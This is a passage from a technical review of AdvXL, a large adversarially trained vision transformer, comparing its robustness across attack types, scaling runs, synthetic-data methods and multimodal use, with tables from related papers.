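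If this ViT-B gained as much from 320-pixel images as the ConvNeXt-L did, it would score about 65% under l2 attacks and 44% under l1 attacks. AdvXL would then lead by only about 5 and 3 points. The true gain may be smaller, because the ViT-B's l∞ accuracy peaked at 256 pixels. RobustBench's model collection includes this ViT-B, so anyone with enough compute could test it against l2 and l1 attacks at 320 pixels.

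Wang and colleagues conclude that using a larger model, more data and longer training together makes a network more robust to attacks it did not train on. AdvXL's high scores support this in absolute terms, but its robustness to l∞ attacks does not carry over unusually well to other attacks. The ViT-B's l2 score was 1.6 points above its l∞ score, while the ViT-g/14's was 0.6 points below, and larger images probably helped the ViT-g/14. For the ConvNeXt-L at 224 pixels, the l2 score was 10.7 points below. Much of AdvXL's advantage over the ConvNeXt-L may come from using a vision transformer.

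Still, better l∞ robustness doesn't guarantee better robustness to l2 or l1 attacks. When Singh and colleagues trained a small ConvNeXt with heavier image augmentation (random distortions and mixtures of the training pictures), its l∞ accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.5%, but its l2 accuracy fell from 42.4% to 38.1% and its l1 accuracy fell from 18.9% to 14.9%.

Details of the first layers can matter even more. In another experiment, they shrank the first convolution of a two-layer ConvStem from 7 × 7 to 3 × 3 pixels. This raised l2 accuracy from 38.8% to 47.8% and l1 accuracy from 18.7% to 27.7%, while l∞ accuracy fell slightly, from 47.6% to 46.2%. They don't explain why the stem has such a large effect. AdvXL uses the ordinary patch layer, so a ConvStem might improve its l2 and l1 scores further.

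The l2 and l1 records are also narrower than the abstract of the AdvXL paper suggests. Wang and colleagues explain in their introduction that these are records among models trained for l∞ robustness. The comparison includes no networks trained directly on l2 or l1 attacks.

### Attacks outside the three budgets

AdvXL's training already covered some of the perturbations that l2 and l1 attacks can make. An l2 attack that spreads its budget evenly over a 336×336 image changes each value by less than 1/255, and training covered changes of up to 4/255. To exceed the training budget, an attack must concentrate its changes on fewer pixels. An l1 budget favours such concentrated changes most, which is consistent with AdvXL's much lower score under l1 attacks.

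Wang and colleagues report no tests of their classifiers with larger l∞ budgets. The ConvNeXt-B from Singh and colleagues trained on the same budget of 4/255, and its accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew:

| l∞ budget | ConvNeXt-B accuracy at 224 pixels (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 75.9 |
| 2/255 | 66.9 |
| 4/255 | 56.1 |
| 6/255 | 43.8 |
| 8/255 | 30.4 |

Brief further training at 8/255 helped only a little. A ConvNeXt-B trained this way reached 33.2% accuracy at that budget and 71.7% on clean images. AdvXL's accuracy starts higher but probably also falls steeply beyond 4/255.

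A patch attack completely replaces a small region of the image, like a sticker on a road sign, and can exceed all three budgets while leaving most of the image untouched. The AdvXL paper contains no patch results, and its l1 and l2 scores are a poor substitute because those budgets are only large enough to completely change a few pixels.

In other models, adversarial training has had mixed effects on robustness to corruptions such as fog, blur and noise, which involve no attacker. When Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with heavy artificial fog, the ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, and the three l∞-trained networks between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on CIFAR-10 when results are averaged over all types of corruption. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, however, an l∞-trained WideResNet-50-2 scores 36.1%, below the 39.5% of an ordinary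 ResNet-50. AdvXL's networks were trained on far more varied pictures than these other networks were, which may help, but their l∞ record is not evidence of robustness to corruptions.

### The cost in clean accuracy

The 30 robust ImageNet models in *VanillaBench* have an average clean accuracy of 73.1%. This is 8.5 points below ordinary networks of matching architectures, 9.5 below the median entry on a public leaderboard of ordinary classifiers, and 17.9 below the best entry. This loss of accuracy has shrunk over time. The robust models from 2019 averaged 62.6%, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%.

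None of the 30 reaches the leaderboard's median of 82.6%. AdvXL's two models, at 83.9%, would be 1.3 points above the median and 7.1 points below the best ordinary model, at 91.0%. But the median is too low a standard for a network with a billion parameters that trained on more than a billion pictures. To measure how much accuracy AdvXL loses in exchange for robustness, we would need the same network trained on the same pictures without attacks, and Wang and colleagues do not report such a model.

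### Tests inside multimodal models

In *Robust-LLaVA*, another research group (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) used AdvXL's released networks as image encoders in LLaVA and attacked them there.

AdvXL's final training on ImageNet labels could have made its encoders hard to connect to language, so researchers first ran a simpler test. They trained one linear layer to map a robust encoder's output to CLIP's embedding of the same image, then measured zero-shot accuracy under PGD-10 with a small budget of 1/255. A ViT-B and a ResNet-101 adversarially trained only on ImageNet fell below 60% on every dataset, while AdvXL's ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 largely kept their robustness.

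They next trained LLaVA with the AdvXL encoders in place, so that the language side could adapt to them. For comparison, they used FARE and Sim-CLIP, another briefly fine-tuned version of CLIP, as drop-in replacements for LLaVA's usual encoder. The table gives CIDEr scores for describing pictures from the COCO dataset, under l∞ attacks of increasing strength:

| Image encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
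|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 126.5 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| FARE | 117.3 | 54.5 | 35.1 | 18.0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.8 | 50.6 | 34.6 | 15.0 |
| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | 108.4 | 88.7 | 73.6 | 43.9 |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 110.4 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 47.1 |

The ViT-g/14 scored more than twice as high as FARE at 4/255, and its relative lead was larger at 8/255, twice the perturbation limit used in AdvXL's training. Results were similar on a second captioning dataset, Flickr30k, where the ViT-g/14 scored 38.8 and FARE scored 18.5 at 4/255.

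The advantage was smaller on TextVQA, a set of questions about text that appears in pictures:

| Image encoder | Clean (%) | 2/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 44.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 33.4 | 15.1 | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 24.9 | 14.6 | 8.9 | 4.7 |
| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | 25.1 | 18.8 | 15.9 | 8.2 |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 24.3 | 18.1 | 14.5 | 10.2 |

On clean pictures, LLaVA's accuracy on these questions was 9.1 points lower with the ViT-g/14 than with FARE. Part of the cause may be that ImageNet labels name objects, so training on them does little to make an encoder preserve written text. Malik and colleagues report about 1.5 times the robustness of earlier methods, averaged over several question-answering datasets, and twice the robustness in captioning. They also report better resistance to common corruptions and to jailbreaks, which are attempts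 to make a model produce harmful content it would normally refuse to produce.

These experiments confirm that the released encoders are robust outside Wang and colleagues' own tests. They provide less evidence about why, because the AdvXL encoders differ from FARE and Sim-CLIP in size and training data, and only the AdvXL encoders had a language model trained to work with them. At 8/255, the ViT-g/14's captioning score averages 35.1 over COCO and Flickr30k, close to the 34.4 that Malik, Naseer and Khan measured in 2026.

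## What the results show about scaling

Wang and colleagues trained eight models to see how robustness changes with network size, dataset size and training length. Each run ended with fine-tuning on 38.4 million full-size ImageNet samples. The last column gives robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy, which is roughly the fraction of correct answers that stay correct under attack.

| Model | Pre-training data | Pre-training samples | Compute (10¹⁰ GFLOPs) | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | Share kept (%) |
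|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0 | 52.5 | 72 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8 | 54.7 | 73 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5 | 54.9 | 72 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8 | 56.1 | 74 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2 | 58.3 | 76 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77 |
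| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5 | 62.2 | 77 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3 | 68.2 | 82 |

### Size, data and training time

The first three runs differ mainly in the size of the network. The ViT-L/16 has about 3.5 times as many parameters as the ViT-B/16 and is 2.2 points more robust. The ViT-H/14 is twice as large as the ViT-L/16 but only 0.2 points more robust, a difference that could easily be chance. The ViT-H/14 classifies more clean images correctly than the ViT-B/16, but it misclassifies the same share of them under attack.

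The ViT-H/14 also has smaller patches and was pre-trained with PGD-2 instead of PGD-1. Smaller patches should help, if anything, and the second attack step made almost no difference to robust accuracy in the ViT-B/16 ablations, so these differences probably don't hide a larger benefit from size.

One pair of runs differs only in the training data. Replacing ImageNet with ImageNet-21K, a larger version with about 13 million pictures in 19,000 categories, raised the ViT-L/16's robust accuracy by 1.4 points with no extra compute. The total number of samples stayed the same, so the model trained on each picture about 20 times instead of 200. Some of the gain may come from the more detailed labels rather than the additional pictures.

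Another pair of runs differs only in the length of training. Tripling the pre-training samples on ImageNet-21K doubled the total compute and added 2.2 points. Wang and colleagues say that training the ViT-L/16 longer on ImageNet alone brought diminishing gains, but they give no figures.

The ViT-H/14 led the ViT-L/16 by 0.2 points on ImageNet and by 2.2 points on ImageNet-21K, even though it pre-trained on smaller images in the ImageNet-21K comparison. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models need larger datasets. But both ImageNet-21K runs were three times as long as the ImageNet runs, so the ViT-H/14 may simply have needed more training. To separate the two explanations, they would have had to train the ViT-H/14 on ImageNet alone for 789 million samples.

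The two web-scale runs each changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. Moving from ImageNet-21K to LAION-400M gave the ViT-L/16 captions instead of labels, more images and more training. The DataComp-1B run then used a larger network, a different dataset, twice as many samples, smaller images and one more attack step. It scored 6.0 points higher than the LAION-400M run.

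### Returns to compute

Replacing the ViT-B/16 with the larger ViT-H/14, both trained on ImageNet, takes about 11 times the compute and adds 2.4 points of robust accuracy, or 0.7 points per doubling of compute. Training the ViT-H/14 on DataComp-1B instead of ImageNet-21K takes 4.8 times the compute and adds 7.7 points, or 3.4 per doubling. This second increase in compute was used to train on 6.5 times as many samples, drawn from a dataset with about 100 times as many images.

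This suggests that data was the bottleneck. A large network that sees the same million pictures 200 times can learn to resist attacks on those pictures without becoming equally robust on new ones. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Robustness on test images gets worse during training while the training loss continues to fall. One could check whether this happened to the ViT-H/14 on ImageNet by comparing its robust accuracy on training and test images.

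The compute total for the DataComp-1B run leaves out the compute used to train its ready-made text encoder. Including all the compute used to train the CLIPA model would lower the gain to about 2.3 points per doubling of compute, still more than three times the gain from a larger network on ImageNet.

Eight runs are too few to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from quantities such as model size and data. Fitting one requires many runs that vary each quantity over a wide range. Only one pair of runs isolates the effect of data and only one isolates the effect of training time, with a single run for each setting. Compute alone is also a poor predictor of the scores. The ViT-H/14 trained on ImageNet used 1.7 times as much compute as the longer ViT-L/16 run on ImageNet-21K, but it was 3.4 points less robust.

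### Signs of saturation

Wang and colleagues saw no saturation point even with 20 times as many pre-training samples as in the first runs, but they report only one training length on DataComp-1B. They would have needed several lengths on the same data to see a plateau.

Comparing the ViT-H/14 with the ViT-g/14 gives better evidence about the effect of model size, because the two record models had the same training data and schedule. The larger ViT-g/14 took 1.6 times the compute and scored 1.2 points higher on l∞ accuracy under AutoAttack, with the same clean accuracy.

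This gain amounts to about 1.8 points per doubling of compute, the same rate as in the step from the ViT-L/16 to the ViT-H/14 on ImageNet-21K. Returns to size therefore had not clearly declined. But the estimate is rough because the gain is small, and the flat clean accuracy could be an early sign of a limit. Training data may also have become the bottleneck again, since the ViT-g/14 had no more of it than the ViT-H/14.

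### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, did fit scaling laws for adversarial training, though on the tiny images of CIFAR-10. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a convolutional network, with 6 to 316 million parameters. The training sets contained up to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality, and the networks saw almost every image only once. With images of perfect quality, their main formula is

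$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here L is a loss that combines performance on clean and attacked images, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the dataset grows, and E would remain even if both were infinite. Lower image quality increases B and E.

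Under the formula, data can become a bottleneck. If D stays fixed, a larger network reduces only the first term, so the loss can't fall below the sum of the other two. AdvXL's ImageNet runs fit this pattern, although Bartoldson and colleagues studied different networks and images.

For high-quality data, they found that the best model size grows roughly as compute to the power of 0.48 and the best dataset size as compute to the power of 0.52. Ten times the compute therefore calls for about 3.0 times as many parameters and 3.3 times as many images. With the worst generator, another of their fitting methods gave exponents of 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for dataset size, so more of the compute should go to the network when the images are poor.

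They tested these predictions by training new models. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and 70.69% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. A model with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% with the same training compute, because it trained on more images. Their largest model reached 73.71% and was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026. Training it took over 10²¹ operations. Wang and colleagues report 6.3 × 10²⁰ for AdvXL's ViT-g/14, so the two records needed broadly similar compute, although the teams may count operations differently.

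The fitted laws also predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Even with unlimited perfect data, matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 chips. This is about a billion times the compute of the record model, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the runs used to fit the laws. It also assumes that training methods don't improve.

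To check whether the predicted limit was real, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model had misclassified. Assuming people would classify all the other test images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to that limit. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made it look like a different one. Without these images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and the human estimate 96.46%.

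Three researchers from one team are a very small sample, and the attacks targeted the network rather than the people. The 90% ceiling doesn't apply to ImageNet, where images are much larger and the usual perturbation budget is half as big. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest testing their findings with vision transformers on ImageNet, but AdvXL's eight runs don't vary model size and data systematically enough for that test.

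### Real and synthetic training images

AdvXL's large gains came with real web images, but other researchers have improved ImageNet robustness with synthetic ones. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, adversarially trained two networks with and without 4 million images from a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into pictures step by step. They tested with AutoAttack at the usual l∞ and l2 budgets:

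| Model | Synthetic images | Clean (%) | l∞ (%) | l2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 73.8 | 51.6 | 53.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.7 | 54.9 | 50.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.9 | 49.4 | 40.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.4 | 54.3 | 43.5 |

The synthetic images improved l∞ accuracy by 3.3 and 4.9 points, but the ViT-B/16 became less robust to l2 attacks, which it had not trained on. More data therefore doesn't always improve robustness to unseen attacks. Both networks started from DINOv3, a family of models that Meta pre-trained on a very large collection of real web images, so the experiment doesn't show that such images are unnecessary.

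Huang and colleagues gained further robustness from the same images by also using the diffusion model during adversarial training. They pushed the classifier's internal representation of each attacked picture towards the diffusion model's representation of the original. With the synthetic images, this raised l∞ accuracy to 55.5% for the ViT-B/16 and 56.4% for the ConvNeXt-B. It also raised the ViT's l2 accuracy to 55.8%, more than making up for the earlier loss.

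*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reached 71.54% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. This is 0.54 points above AdvXL, or 27 images in a test of 5,000, so the two results are practically equal. Wu and colleagues credit both synthetic data and larger models. They also found that the training loss could oscillate and lead to overfitting, and they developed ways to reduce this. Synthetic images can evidently support robustness at AdvXL's level, but the score alone doesn't show whether using them takes fewer resources.

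Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, warn that synthetic data may inflate robustness scores. They found that large synthetic datasets contain images much more similar to the test images than the original training images are. Robustness improved most on the test images with the closest matches, and training on the most similar 1% of the synthetic images could give about the same robustness as training on all of them.

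The scores may still be accurate. If a generator has never seen the test images, its output should resemble new pictures of the same kind as closely as it resembles the test images, and a model should do equally well on both. The scores would be more misleading about pictures from other sources, which have fewer close matches in the synthetic dataset.

Web data carries a more direct risk, because it can contain the test images themselves. To try to prevent this, *DataComp* (2023) removed exact and near duplicates of images in its evaluation sets, which include ImageNet, from the pool of web images later filtered to make DataComp-1B. Its detector could also recognise copies with different cropping, compression or colours, and it flagged about 2.8% of the downloaded samples.

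Some copies may have been missed, but earlier evidence suggests that they would have little effect on clean accuracy. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) reports that 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images had near duplicates in JFT-300M, Google's collection of 300 million web images. Removing them from the test barely changed the results. The experiment didn't measure robust accuracy, which might depend more on duplicates.

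### Scale without adversarial training

Scale also helps ordinary models withstand some kinds of altered images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They changed colours, laid geometric patterns over pictures, inserted objects, and used existing sets of corrupted photographs and artistic renditions. These alterations had no size limit and used no information from inside the models. The researchers measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correct classifications that an alteration turned into errors.

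Taken separately, a tenfold increase in training data went with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in the success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a fall of 13.4. But larger models also tended to have more training data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of data almost disappeared:

$$\text{success rate} = -0.46 \log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53 \log_{10}(\text{parameters}) + 137.67$$

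This seems to contradict AdvXL's results, where adding data helped a large network much more than adding parameters had. But the 36 models also differ in architecture, training method and data quality, so the fit can't isolate the effect of the amount of data. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many. When Zimmerli and colleagues compared CLIP models with the same architecture, those with more training data were almost always more robust.

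The alterations are also very different from AutoAttack. Zimmerli and colleagues did not test gradient-based attacks and leave open whether their trends would hold under such attacks. Scale makes adversarial training more effective but has not replaced it. OpenAI's CLIP, which trained on 400 million images, had a robust accuracy of 0% in the ΔCLIP comparison.

### Robust accuracy and human judgement

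Even a very robust classifier may categorize pictures differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed. For example, one classifier might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. The researchers then asked 60 people to choose between the two categories, with ten people judging each picture.

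On pictures designed to make two of the four classifiers disagree, each classifier matched individual human choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Each human choice agreed with exactly one of the two classifiers, so the average over all four had to be 50%. But in simulations, a classifier that classified the pictures as people do agreed with them at least 85% of the time.

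Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust models that they had not used to make the pictures. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Neither a model's size nor its robust accuracy correlated significantly with how often it agreed with participants.

A likely reason is that adversarial training only teaches a network to keep the same answer within a small distance of each training picture. It gives little guidance on where the boundaries between categories should be in the much larger space between pictures. The study did not include AdvXL, which has higher robust accuracy than any model it tested. Training on web images and captions might bring AdvXL's categories closer to human ones, but its higher robust accuracy is not evidence of this.
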